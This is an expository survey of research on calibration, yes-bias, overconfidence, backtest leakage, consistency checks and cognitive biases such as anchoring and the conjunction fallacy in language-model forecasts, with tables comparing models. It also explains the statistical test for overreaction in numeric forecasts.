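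Most of the models were overconfident, mainly about events to which they gave high probabilities. Forecasts below 10% were fairly accurate. GPT-4.1 was close to perfectly calibrated for forecasts up to about 70%, but events it gave higher probabilities happened much less often than forecast. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, gave probabilities close to 100% to events that happened half the time. OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro came closest to good calibration. Lu judged calibration from plots, without calculating a calibration error or fitting a slope, so the size of the overconfidence is uncertain.

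Errors at only one end of the scale also suggest a yes-bias. If a model is accurate about unlikely events but too high about likely ones, its average forecast is too high unless errors in the middle of the scale offset this. Suppose a model's 5% forecasts are accurate but its 90% forecasts come true 70% of the time. Its recalibration line has a slope of 0.74, which indicates overconfidence, and an intercept of −0.77, which indicates a yes-bias. A correction that only moved forecasts towards 50% would make the accurate 5% forecasts too high.

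The models' Brier scores ran from 0.135 for o3 to 0.274 for GPT-4o-mini, and Lu treats anything below 0.25 as better than random. That standard is lenient if most of the events don't happen. In a spring 2025 Metaculus tournament for AI systems, which Murphy also used as a test set, only 25 of 113 questions resolved yes. If Lu's questions had a similar share, someone who answered 22% every time would score 0.17. Only o3, o3-pro, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini beat that score. The other eight models, including two versions of Claude and two of DeepSeek, would then have scored better by answering 22% to every question.

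### Scientific results that did and didn't appear

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of outcomes. Its questions are based on 4,760 scientific results from January 2024 to March 2026, taken from *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell*, popular AI papers and AI leaderboards. GPT-4o turned the abstracts into questions about whether someone would achieve the result by a certain date. It also wrote altered versions, such as ones with a higher threshold or an extra condition. The correct answer is yes for the 2,755 questions about real results and no for the 3,656 altered ones, so the correct answer is yes for 43% of all questions.

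| Model | Answered yes to real results | Answered yes to altered results | Average confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | 93% | 91% | 76% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 47% | 51% | 56% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 30% | 71% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 23% | 73% | 52% |
| GPT-OSS | 18% | 22% | 71% | 52% |

The six models varied widely in how often they answered yes, but whether a result was real made little difference to their answers. Four of them answered yes slightly more often to the altered versions. Always answering no would have been right 57% of the time, more often than any of the models. Wu and colleagues measure a model's bias toward yes or no by subtracting its accuracy on altered results from its accuracy on real ones. The index runs from −1 for a model that always answers no to +1 for one that always answers yes. GPT-4o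 scores −0.6, GPT-5.4 +0.2 and LLaMA 3.3 +0.8.

This index overstates the directional bias in the probabilities. A forecaster who knows they can't tell real results from altered ones does best to forecast 43% for every question, because 43% of the answers were yes. Those forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but if the forecaster has to answer yes or no, every answer will be no and the score will be −1. If each model is equally confident in its yes and no answers, a rough conversion back into probabilities gives an average of about 37% for GPT-4o and 55% for GPT-5.4. By this estimate, GPT-5.4 has a larger directional bias than GPT-4o, 12 points towards yes compared with 6 towards no, even though its index is milder. LLaMA 3.3's bias is still the largest, at about 29 points.

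Some of the yes answers counted as errors may also be correct. An altered question counts as no because the abstract doesn't support it, but that doesn't show that nobody achieved the result. One original paper found that interactions between metal atoms dominate the effects of the oxide that supports a catalyst. The altered question is about particles smaller than 2 nanometres, a size the abstract doesn't mention, and the finding could well hold for them too. Other altered questions have firmer answers, such as the one about whether any AI system would reach 90% on a coding leaderboard by June 2025. The measured yes-bias of GPT-5.4 and LLaMA 3.3 is therefore probably somewhat too large, and GPT-4o's no-bias somewhat too small.

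The overconfidence is harder to explain away. Four of the models were about 70% to 73% confident on average but right about half the time, a gap of around 20 points. LLaMA 3.3's gap was 31 points. DeepSeek R1 appears to do best, with a gap of 8 points, but it may have reported the probability of the event instead of its confidence in its answer. In one published example, it answers no with a confidence of 0.35. A forecaster who thought no was only 35% likely would answer yes, so 0.35 is probably the chance that the event happens. If DeepSeek often did this, its average confidence is understated and not comparable with the other models'.

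The same models did very differently when Wu and colleagues asked how a result would come about and offered four technical approaches, one of them from the real paper. GPT-5.4 was 85% confident and right 82% of the time, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 both figures were 72%. The other four models were overconfident by 32 to 39 points. GPT-5.4 and Claude were therefore quite well calibrated on one kind of question about a scientific result and badly calibrated on another, a difference that a single calibration figure for "science" would hide.

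### Recalled facts and future events

A model could be well calibrated about facts but overconfident about the future, or the reverse, because the two depend on different abilities. When a model is asked for a country's capital, its confidence should match how reliably it recalls such facts. Nobody yet knows the result of next year's election, so a well-calibrated forecast depends on estimating how often similar evidence is followed by the event.

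Wu and colleagues offer a partial comparison because some of their results appeared before a model's knowledge cutoff and others after it. They measured calibration before and after the cutoff for 500 results. On yes/no questions, these models were no more overconfident after their cutoffs than before. With real and altered questions weighted equally, GPT-5.4's overconfidence fell from about 20 points to 14 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 23 to 16, while DeepSeek R1's stayed at about 9. On multiple-choice questions, however, DeepSeek's overconfidence rose from 25 to 33 points.

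This comparison is a poor test of recall, because the models seem to have recalled very little. On the full set of questions, GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time about results from before its cutoff and 49% of the time about later ones. Either training left it with no usable memory of most of the earlier papers, or it did not connect them with questions phrased as forecasts. The comparison does show that a model can be just as overconfident about results it could have read as about results from after its cutoff.

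With unrestricted web search, the model can look for the paper itself, so the questions become factual ones. For results published after its cutoff, GPT-5.4's Brier score on the real ones improved from 0.242 to 0.016, close to perfect, but its overconfidence on the altered versions grew from 21 points to 51. On the question about catalyst particles, for example, GPT-5.4 found the paper in *Science*, matched its main finding to the question, and answered yes, overlooking the limit of 2 nanometres. Recalibration fitted to true forecasts would be poorly suited to correcting this kind of error, because the model missed a condition in the question while it had the relevant paper.

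### Why the direction of the error changes

Murphy mentions, without giving figures, that his forecasting system tends to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. All the DBnomics questions in this test are about whether a French weather station will record a higher temperature on some later date than on the starting date, so the result doesn't show that the system is underconfident about economics.

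In the version of the system that Murphy compares with its rivals, a statistical formula answers these questions instead of the language model. It counts how many temperatures from the same time of year, over about 14 years, were above the temperature on the starting date. Any underconfidence in those forecasts therefore comes from the formula.

It may also be largely luck. The 40 temperature questions cover 29 stations, but the weather at those stations is very similar, with an average correlation of 0.93 between any two. The questions start from only two dates, each compared with three later dates, so the test contains about six independent comparisons. At Mont-de-Marsan, in the south-west, the temperature was 14.4°C ten days before the first starting date and 11.7°C on that date. If the rest of France was also unusually cool that day, nearly every station would be warmer a week later.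 In that batch, 95% of the temperature questions resolved yes. A sensible forecast of 65% or 70% would then look badly underconfident, though it would have looked badly overconfident if the starting day had been warm.

The Polymarket finding does concern the language model, though the fault was probably small. When Murphy recalibrated the forecasts of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system's main model, the overall score did not clearly improve.

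**Model version.** Wu and colleagues gave every model the same questions, and their results are the clearest evidence that bias depends on the model itself. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, leaned in opposite directions. Nothing in the results explains the change, and the bias does not shift steadily with newer models, since Claude Sonnet 4.5, released between the two, leaned towards no. A correction fitted to one version could therefore make its successor's forecasts worse. None of these studies covers the models released in the second half of 2026, so the direction of their errors on such questions is unknown.

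**The share of events that happen.** A model's measured overconfidence can depend on how many of the questions have yes as the answer. Among results published after its cutoff, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without search was overconfident by 45 points on the real results and underconfident by 12 on the altered ones. It tended to answer no, which is usually wrong for real results and usually right for altered ones. If 21% of the answers were yes, close to the 22% in the spring 2025 Metaculus tournament, the two gaps would cancel and Claude's average confidence would match its accuracy. GPT-5.4 was overconfident on both groups, by 7 and 21 points, so it would be overconfident on any mix of them.

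Measured directional bias also depends on the mix of questions. In Murphy's two batches, 13% and 8% of the Polymarket questions resolved yes, so a forecaster who said 50% to everything would appear to lean heavily towards yes. On the temperature questions, 95% and 80% resolved yes, so the same forecasts would appear to lean heavily towards no. The proportion of yes outcomes can also change quickly within one source. On questions about whether a share price would rise, 20% resolved yes in the first batch and 45% in the second, which began two weeks later. Murphy considers 50% about the best possible forecast for these questions, yet it would show a yes-bias of 30 points in the first batch and 5 in the second.

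**Access to news.** Search can change a model's bias even when it reveals nothing about the outcome. Wu and colleagues also let models search only for material from before their cutoff. For results after the cutoff, search raised GPT-5.4's overconfidence on the altered versions from 21 points to 46, but lowered it on the real results from 7 points to about zero. We would expect this pattern if search made the model say yes more often. Articles about active research on a subject may make any specific claim about it seem more likely, including a false one. Search affected Claude Sonnet 4.5 much less, lowering its overconfidence on the real results only from 45 points to 43. Two studies of GPT-5.4 can therefore disagree and both be right if only one supplies articles.

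**Averaging several forecasts.** Averaging several runs of a model can reduce overconfidence or turn it into underconfidence, as averaging the forecasts of a group of people can. Lu's results are weak evidence of this. For eight of the 12 models, the mean of the five forecasts scored slightly better than the median, by at most 0.007 on the Brier score. This would be expected if some runs were too extreme and the mean moderated them.

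Runs of one model often agree so closely that averaging them makes little difference. When Murphy had Gemini 3.1 Pro keep a running summary of the evidence, the standard deviation between runs on market questions fell from 9 percentage points to 3. Five runs that close together provide little more independent information than one, and their average keeps any overconfidence they share.

**Failed runs.** Some apparent caution is only a technical fault. Murphy's program recorded 50% whenever a run failed to produce a forecast. In early experiments with the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, one version of the agent submitted forecasts on just 6% of market questions, so almost all of its recorded forecasts were 50%. Plotting them would have made the model look extremely underconfident, when in fact it had rarely produced a forecast. Even one failed run pulls the average toward 50%. If four runs give 95%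 and the fifth is recorded as 50%, the average is 86%, or 91% when averaged in log odds.

**The form of the request.** Lu also gave the models the same news articles and asked them to write a script, set on the day the question resolved, in which two famous forecasters discuss what happened. The two Claude Sonnet models became underconfident, giving a probability of about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time. Their knowledge and evidence hadn't changed, so this reversal came from the instructions alone.

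### What leakage does to a measured bias

Most of these results come from backtests. Paleka and colleagues give two broad reasons for caution about such tests: leakage, and the risk that a good score will not carry over to real forecasting. Both problems affect measurements of bias as well as accuracy.

Leakage usually hides overconfidence. Suppose a model always forecasts 90% or 10% and is right 75% of the time. It is overconfident by 15 points, and its recalibration line has a slope of 0.50. Now suppose information about the outcome leaks into one question in five, and the model gets all of those right but still forecasts 90% or 10%. It is now right 80% of the time, so its measured overconfidence falls to 10 points and the slope rises to 0.63. A correction fitted to this backtest would be too weak for live questions, whose outcomes can't leak because they haven't happened yet.

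Leakage can also bias forecasts towards yes, because news coverage favours events that happened. For example, suppose 30% of the events in a test happen, and a model's forecasts average 30% overall and 50% for the events that happen. If searches reveal the outcome of one in five of the events that happen, and the model raises its forecasts for those to 95%, its overall average rises to 32.7%. This apparent yes-bias of nearly 3 points would disappear in live use. Unrestricted searches had a larger effect of this kind in the science test, where finding the real paper made GPT-5.4 more likely to say yes to a claim that the paper did not support.

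Murphy tried to keep later information out in four ways. The search engine returned only pages dated before the forecast, a second language model filtered out results that mentioned later events, the tools for data series stopped at the forecast date, and the program blocked websites likely to show the answer. Another model then audited 2,272 search results and classified 341 as leaks, of which the filter had removed 320.

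The 21 flagged results that got through make up the 1.5% mentioned earlier. That figure understates the exposure, because each question draws on many results and a single page can be enough to answer it. At least one flagged result got through on 14 of the 76 questions (18%) for which the system searched the web. It is unknown how many of those forecasts changed because of this.

The filter also removed 577 results that the auditor considered harmless. One was a page about typical June weather in Dijon, which the filter misclassified as containing later information because it mentioned June 2025. A live forecaster would have seen such pages, so strict filtering can leave a model with less evidence than it would have when forecasting live. The data tools cut off each series at the forecast date, but this does not restore the numbers that people saw at the time, because statistical agencies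 revise old figures.

Lu checked for leaked news more directly by comparing two sets of questions. For 334 questions, the news service searched its archive afterwards, using a date limit. For the other 130, Lu collected the articles on the day each question opened, when nothing could leak. The Brier scores on the first and second sets were similar, at 0.135 and 0.138 for o3 and 0.154 and 0.158 for GPT-4.1. This makes large leaks less likely, but the sets contain different questions, and for o3 even a difference of 0.03 could be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't test whether a model learned the outcomes in training. The version of o3 that Lu tested dates from April 2025, after the questions had closed, so the only protection against this is its stated training cutoff of May 2024.

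Even a backtest without leaks may use unrepresentative questions. At each starting date, Murphy could use only about 100 of the 250 market questions, because the rest had not resolved by April 2026. He later ran the system on every available question since the model's cutoff, which gave 23,150 outcomes. On a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 100, where higher is better, the system scored about 69 on the full set and 72 on the original test. The original test's market questions were 6.5 points easier than those in the full set, and its data questions were slightly harder. Many easy questions are about events that are nearly certain to happen or nearly certain not to, so they are a weak test of calibration at middling probabilities, where a forecaster's judgement matters most.

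## Experiments with paired and reworded questions

Researchers can detect a bias before any outcome is known. If a model gives a student a 70% chance of passing an exam and, in a separate conversation, a 40% chance of failing it, at least one forecast is wrong. Researchers look for such contradictions by asking about an event and its opposite. They also change a detail that should make no difference, such as a number the user mentions in passing, and check whether the forecast changes.

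These tests don't require news or waiting for outcomes, and leakage affects them much less. But forecasts can be consistent with each other and still be badly wrong. For example, someone who gives a fair coin a 90% chance of heads and a 10% chance of tails would pass, because the two probabilities add up to 100%.

### OptimismBench

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, applied the method to good and bad outcomes. They wrote 60 short scenarios about study, work projects, business, public policy, health habits and everyday life. In one, a student has attended most classes before a final exam but still finds some topics unfamiliar. The model gives a whole number from 0 to 100 for the chance that the student passes and, in a separate request, for the chance that the student doesn't. Each model answered every question five to ten times. The score for a scenario is

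score = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

and Cho and Koshiyama interpret a positive average as optimism. On the exam question, GPT-5.4 gave 72% for passing and 20% for failing in one run, a score of −8, although its average over all the scenarios was +10.0.

| Model | Score | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | +16.6 | Mistral Small | +9.6 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +13.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | +6.3 |
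| GPT-5.4-mini | +13.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.1 |
| Mistral Large | +12.2 | Gemini Flash 3 | +5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | +11.2 | GLM-4.5-Air | +5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +10.3 | Gemini Pro 3.1 | +4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +10.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −5.1 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | +9.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.7 |

All 16 scores are too far from zero to be due to chance. They seem to be stable properties of the models, at least on these scenarios. In a comparison across six languages, scores had a standard deviation of 7.2 points between models but 1.5 points between languages for the same model. In the two models tested, changing the person in the scenario from a stranger to "you" or a friend moved the score by less than 2 points, which counts against the idea that the models were flattering the user.

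The error disappeared on 15 items where the scenario stated the probability, such as one about an investor who funds 10% of applicants. Every model repeated the stated figure, and the average score was zero. So the models can do the arithmetic, and the contradictions arise when they have to estimate the probability themselves.

### Overstatement or optimism

The score equals P(success) + P(failure) − 100. Swapping the two probabilities leaves it unchanged, so it doesn't show whether a model favours success or failure. The table also gives the chance of success implied by both answers together, which is the average of P(success) and 100 − P(failure).

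| P(success) | P(failure) | Score | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | +20 | 50 |
| 70 | 50 | +20 | 60 |
| 50 | 70 | +20 | 40 |
| 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

A model that gives a student a 60% chance of passing and a 60% chance of failing overstates whichever outcome it is asked about, without favoring success or failure. A model that gives 70% and 30% scores zero, even though it is too optimistic by 20 points if half of such students pass. A positive score therefore shows a yes-bias, but not necessarily optimism.

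Cho and Koshiyama also report the two averages separately for six models, using a smaller set of runs. The last column is calculated from these averages.

| Model | P(success) | P(failure) | Score | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 47 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51 |
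| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47 |

The scores span 21 points, but the implied chances of success span only about 5. GPT-5.4 gave failure a slightly higher average probability than success. Gemini Pro 3.1, an optimist by its score, implied a slightly lower chance of success than Claude Sonnet 4.6, a pessimist by its score. These models differ mainly in how far they overstate or understate the outcome in the question, and hardly at all in how they weigh success against failure.

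The scenarios are invented and have no outcomes, so nobody can tell whether an implied 46% or 51% is itself optimistic. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that GPT-5.4-mini inflates both probabilities. They also conclude that Sonnet underestimates good outcomes and judges bad ones almost accurately, but this conclusion assumes that the right answer averages 50%, which the design does not guarantee.

The same problem affects a smaller test, in which seven models rated how strongly they would recommend acting and not acting. Six had negative scores, which Cho and Koshiyama interpret as caution. Llama 3.3 scored −69.6, which means its two ratings added up to about 30 out of a possible 200, so it advised against both acting and not acting.

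Overstatement also occurs when neither outcome is good or bad. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) used 24 small worlds, each with exactly two possible outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue. Three small open models gave the two outcomes probabilities that did not sum to one, and the discrepancy was two to ten times larger than the change caused by paraphrasing. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested Jev, a model built for making decisions, on 480 statements and their negations. Jev answered yes to both statements in 31 pairs and no to both in one pair.

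The direction of the bias can change even within one model. When Imel and Qi simulated a network of agents that exchange opinions, Qwen3-4B's probabilities for a claim and its opposite summed to 118% on average. The sum fell to 89% when they added a source document. In OptimismBench, Qwen3-4B's answers summed to about 85%, though this may have been a different release. Still, the scores have some connection with real forecasts. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3, both positive here, also leaned towards yes on Wu and colleagues' questions about scientific results, while GPT-OSS leaned towards no there.

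People largely avoid this error when there are only two possibilities. In support theory, Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed that a person weighs the evidence that comes to mind for an event A against the evidence for its alternative B:

P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the strength of that evidence. A question about B uses the same two quantities, so the two answers sum to 100%, and in the experiments that Tversky and Koehler reviewed they came close to doing so. Sums rise well above 100% when an event is split into several parts and people judge each part separately, because naming the parts brings more evidence to mind.

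The models' contradictions about simple opposites therefore don't look like a bias inherited from people. Human optimism, which overestimates good outcomes and underestimates bad ones, would largely cancel out in the OptimismBench score. But Cho and Koshiyama did not test their scenarios on people, so this comparison between models and people relies on answers to different questions.

### Consistency checks for forecasters

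In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to real forecasting questions and ten rules of probability. For example, the chances of an event and its negation should sum to one, a paraphrase should leave the forecast unchanged, and the chance of A times the chance of B given A should equal the chance of both.

To put all ten on one scale, they treat the forecasts as prices in an automated market and calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee whatever happened. For forecasts p and q of an event and its negation, the profit is

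−2 × log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Forecasts of 50% and 60% add up to 110% and give about 0.01, the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% add up to 90%, which is also ten points from 100%, but they give 0.057 because the same gap matters more near 0% and 100%.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on 58% of questions from forecasting platforms and 52% of questions written from news articles. It failed the paraphrase check almost as often, on 56% and 53%. Many of its negation failures may therefore have come from unstable answers. The profit measure can't distinguish these from a yes-bias because it gives the size of an inconsistency but not its direction.

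More consistent models also tended to be more accurate. The size of a model's violations of the conditional rule correlated with its Brier score at 0.92 on the platform questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so that check alone is a poor guide to accuracy. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes it perfectly. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy one rule, neither its accuracy nor its consistency on other rules reliably improved.

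Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 newer models on share prices. They divided the next day's return into four ranges and asked, one question at a time, about all 14 events that these ranges can form. They measured inconsistency by the guaranteed profit per unit staked from a Dutch book, a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. This profit equals the smallest adjustment that would make the forecasts consistent, where the size of an adjustment is the largest change to any single forecast. One model gave 40.0% and 38.3% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.7% to the two combined. Moving each of the three forecasts by 1.1 points closes the 3.3-point gap.

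The adjustment averaged 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model, and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. The 15 models differed far less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. GPT-OSS-120B's OptimismBench score of +6.3 converts to an adjustment of about 3 points. The model was far more consistent when it had 60 days of returns than when it had only a vague description of someone's plans.

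Asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one request removed nearly all of the inconsistency, though this doesn't help a user who asks only a single question. Asking about outcomes together may explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models scored very well on consistency between the possible outcomes of one real event.

The newest models also do well on demanding checks, at least when the information is complete. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gave seven models invented records and asked them to infer a hidden cause. The chance of an outcome should equal the average of its chances under each possible cause, weighted by how likely each cause is. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 deviated from this rule by an average of 0.08 and 0.12 in log odds, or 2 to 3 percentage points near 50%. However, every question had an exact answer, as did the OptimismBench items with stated probabilities,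 on which no model erred.

### Anchors and irrelevant details

In Tversky and Kahneman's classic experiment on anchoring, a wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65 before people estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, a difference equal to 36% of the distance between the anchors. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) repeated the experiment and variations on it with six small, older models. Most of the shifts were in the direction of the anchor, but their size varied widely.

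*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested models on 50 factual questions with anchors that were 1.5 times too high or too low and were described as the output of a random number generator. Qwen3-8B scored 0.95 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.04 on an index where 0 means the anchors had no effect and 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small average scores. However, a model doesn't need the anchor if it can recall the answer, and GPT-6.1 Sol could recall so many of the answers that Jhang dropped the formal anchoring tests for it. These models may not resist anchors as well when forecasting, because nobody knows the answer yet.

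Andrews and Sarkar did test forecasts, by adding a short note from the user before the question about a share. "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts less consistent, and so did a remark about having had coffee. The largest effects came from a user's gut feeling of "around 70%" and from "I'm feeling really optimistic about this". The worst notes raised the inconsistency about tenfold, but only to around 2 points. The model was therefore slightly sensitive to anchors in forecasts, although it hardly reacted to them in questions about facts.

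A pull towards 70% would also produce overstatement. If forecasts for an event and its opposite sum to 100%, and each moves a tenth of the way towards 70%, they will then sum to 104%. Andrews and Sarkar's measure has no sign, so it can't be used to tell whether this happened.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) created 2,430 versions of a single anchoring experiment by varying the model, the instructions, the distance of the anchor, the way of presenting it, the question and the treatment of outliers. It argues that researchers who choose among such versions can reach conflicting conclusions about whether models anchor at all.

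### Framing, defaults and hindsight

Cho and Koshiyama found that replacing one discouraging sentence of context with an encouraging one raised GPT-5.4's estimates by about 20 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 26. But the sentences contained real evidence, such as a founder's ten years of experience in the industry, so a large shift isn't necessarily a bias.

In one of Jhang's experiments, the model read either the success rates of two groups or their failure rates, then estimated the overall chance of success. This is a fair test of framing because both versions give the same information and have the same correct answer. Asking for five estimates with weights, instead of five without, widened the gap between the answers to the two versions by 3.9 points. The size of a framing effect can therefore depend on the answer format as well as the frame.

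Other human biases were weak or absent in the models. People tend to favour the current state of affairs and options selected for them in advance. To test for this, Jhang labelled one of two options as the status quo or the default, explained that the label was random, and asked for the probability that this option was better for the person concerned. No model showed a confirmed effect, though small effects could have gone undetected. Advice from an informed adviser, which is a good reason to change an estimate, moved every model's estimate by more than 5 points.

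The models also handled base rates well in problems that stated all the numbers needed. Suppose that 1% of people have a condition, and a test detects 90% of cases but gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only an 8.3% chance of having the condition. People often give much higher figures because they neglect the 1% base rate, whereas all six model configurations gave nearly correct answers.

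People who know that an event happened overestimate how likely they would have thought it beforehand. Jhang told models the outcome of everyday situations, then asked them to set it aside and predict from the situation alone. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the actual outcome slightly lower probabilities than when they had not been told it, the reverse of the human error. Sonnet's probabilities were 3.9 points higher when it was not instructed to set the outcome aside. The way researchers ask about past events therefore affects models' answers, as it does in a backtest.

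### Conjunctions

Two things can't be more likely together than one of them alone. People often break this rule when a description makes the combination sound plausible. In the best-known example, many people judge that Linda, a philosophy graduate, is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. In a similar task, *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) found that ChatGPT chose the combination in 18 of 20 trials and people chose it in 10 of 20.

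Later models break the rule less often than people. Jhang cites a 2026 comparison of probability judgments in which GPT-5 broke it 18.8% of the time and people 58.5%. In Cho and Koshiyama's tests, the rate was zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3, 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10% for Mistral Large. The human rate also varies. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) describes an experiment in which paying people reduced it from 58% to 33%.

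Famous problems are a poor test because a model may have learned the answer. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports that Jev answered the original version of a conjunction problem correctly all 500 times, but got an edited version with the same logic wrong all 500 times. To avoid familiar problems, Jhang wrote new character sketches. Asking the questions in separate requests, rather than together, raised the combination's estimated probability by 2.3 to 3.4 points relative to that of its less likely part. Even with separate requests, the combination was still rated less likely than that part, on average, by Sonnet 5.5 and by Gemini 3.8 Flash with more reasoning.

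Individual violations don't always mean bias. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) explains how random variation in people's judgments can produce them. Suppose someone's estimates average 10% for the single event and 9% for the combination, and each estimate varies by about 3 points between occasions. Their estimate for the combination will then be higher about 41% of the time, even though the averages are in the right order. Symmetrical variation like this can't push the rate above 50%, so the human rate of 58.5% needs another explanation, while GPT-5's rate of 18.8% might not.

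*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that when earlier models judged the probability of the same event repeatedly, their answers varied most for intermediate probabilities and least near 0% and 100%, as people's do.

Models that never broke the conjunction rule still made mistakes when adjusting their probabilities to evidence. When Cho and Koshiyama gave five models progressively stronger evidence for or against an outcome, the models moved their probabilities the wrong way in 28% to 33% of the English comparisons. A forecaster that follows news over several months needs to adjust correctly to evidence far more than it needs to avoid breaking the conjunction rule.

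### What post-training changes

Some developers publish a model both before and after post-training, so researchers can measure what that stage does. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 such pairs on the OptimismBench scenarios.

| Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 |
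| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 |

Post-training lowered every Qwen model's score and raised every Llama model's. The Gemma model's score changed the most, rising by more than 50 points. Each pair shares the same earlier training, so this is good evidence that post-training can determine whether a model overstates or understates the outcome in a question.

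A lower score isn't always an improvement. Three of the five Qwen models ended closer to zero and two ended further from it. The smallest Llama model became more consistent, while the other three became less consistent.

The evidence for a difference between families is weaker than nine independent pairs would provide. Models from one developer probably share much of their post-training, so the nine pairs may be closer to two independent observations. Some of the starting scores are also unreliable, because before post-training the two Llama 3.1 models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time and the Mistral model 11% of the time. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Llama's training rewarded helpfulness and Qwen's rewarded truthfulness more, but they present this as an untested hypothesis.

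Post-training has a more uniform effect on confidence in factual answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested six models on multiple-choice exam questions. Their calibration error, measured from token probabilities, rose by 0.13 on average after post-training, and by another 0.03 when the questions were formatted as a chat. One explanation in earlier research is that the reward models used to score answers in post-training favour confident answers whether or not they are correct.

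The same experimenters then presented identical answers either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. On average, the models stated about 18 points more confidence in the answers presented as their own. A forecasting agent that rereads and revises its earlier forecasts might be reluctant to abandon them for the same reason, though experiments with exam questions can't establish this.

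Three models appear in both studies. Post-training raised the calibration error of all three on exam questions, from 0.04 to 0.24 for Qwen3-4B, from 0.07 to 0.17 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama-3.1-70B. On OptimismBench, however, Qwen3-4B's score fell by 16 points, while the scores of the two Llama models rose by 20 and 15. The Qwen model came to understate how likely the outcomes in the questions were, and the Llama models came to overstate it. Knowing that post-training has made a model overconfident is therefore not enough to tell whether its forecasts will be too high or too low.

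## Forecasts of prices, economic figures and dates

Number series allow a more precise test of bias than questions about whether an event will happen. If a computer generates the series from a known formula, researchers can calculate the best possible forecast and compare it with the forecaster's answer. For real series such as share returns, long records show how past values have related to later ones.

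Economists have mainly looked for extrapolation, which means forecasting that recent movements will continue. This is sensible for some series, since unemployment that is high this month will probably be high next month. It becomes a bias when forecasts follow recent values more closely than the series itself does. A related error is overreaction, or changing a forecast by more than the new information warrants.

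### The test for overreaction

The usual test needs two forecasts of the same number, one from before a new figure arrives and one from after. Researchers then fit the line

outcome − later forecast = a + b × (later forecast − earlier forecast)

The left side is the forecast error, and the bracket on the right is the revision. If b is negative, forecasts tend to be too high after upward revisions and too low after downward ones, which indicates overreaction. A positive b indicates underreaction.

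Suppose each day's value in a series is half the previous day's value plus a random shock that averages zero. Wednesday's value is 0, so three forecasters all predict 0 for Friday. Thursday's value then turns out to be 20, which makes 10 the best forecast for Friday.

| New forecast for Friday | Revision | Average error | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | +15 | −5 | −0.33 |
| 10 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | +5 | +5 | +1 |

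The coefficient measures the error as a share of the revision, so it doesn't show how large the error is. If each day's value were unrelated to the last, the best forecast for Friday would still be 0. Someone who raised the forecast to 1 and someone who raised it to 15 would then both have a b of −1.

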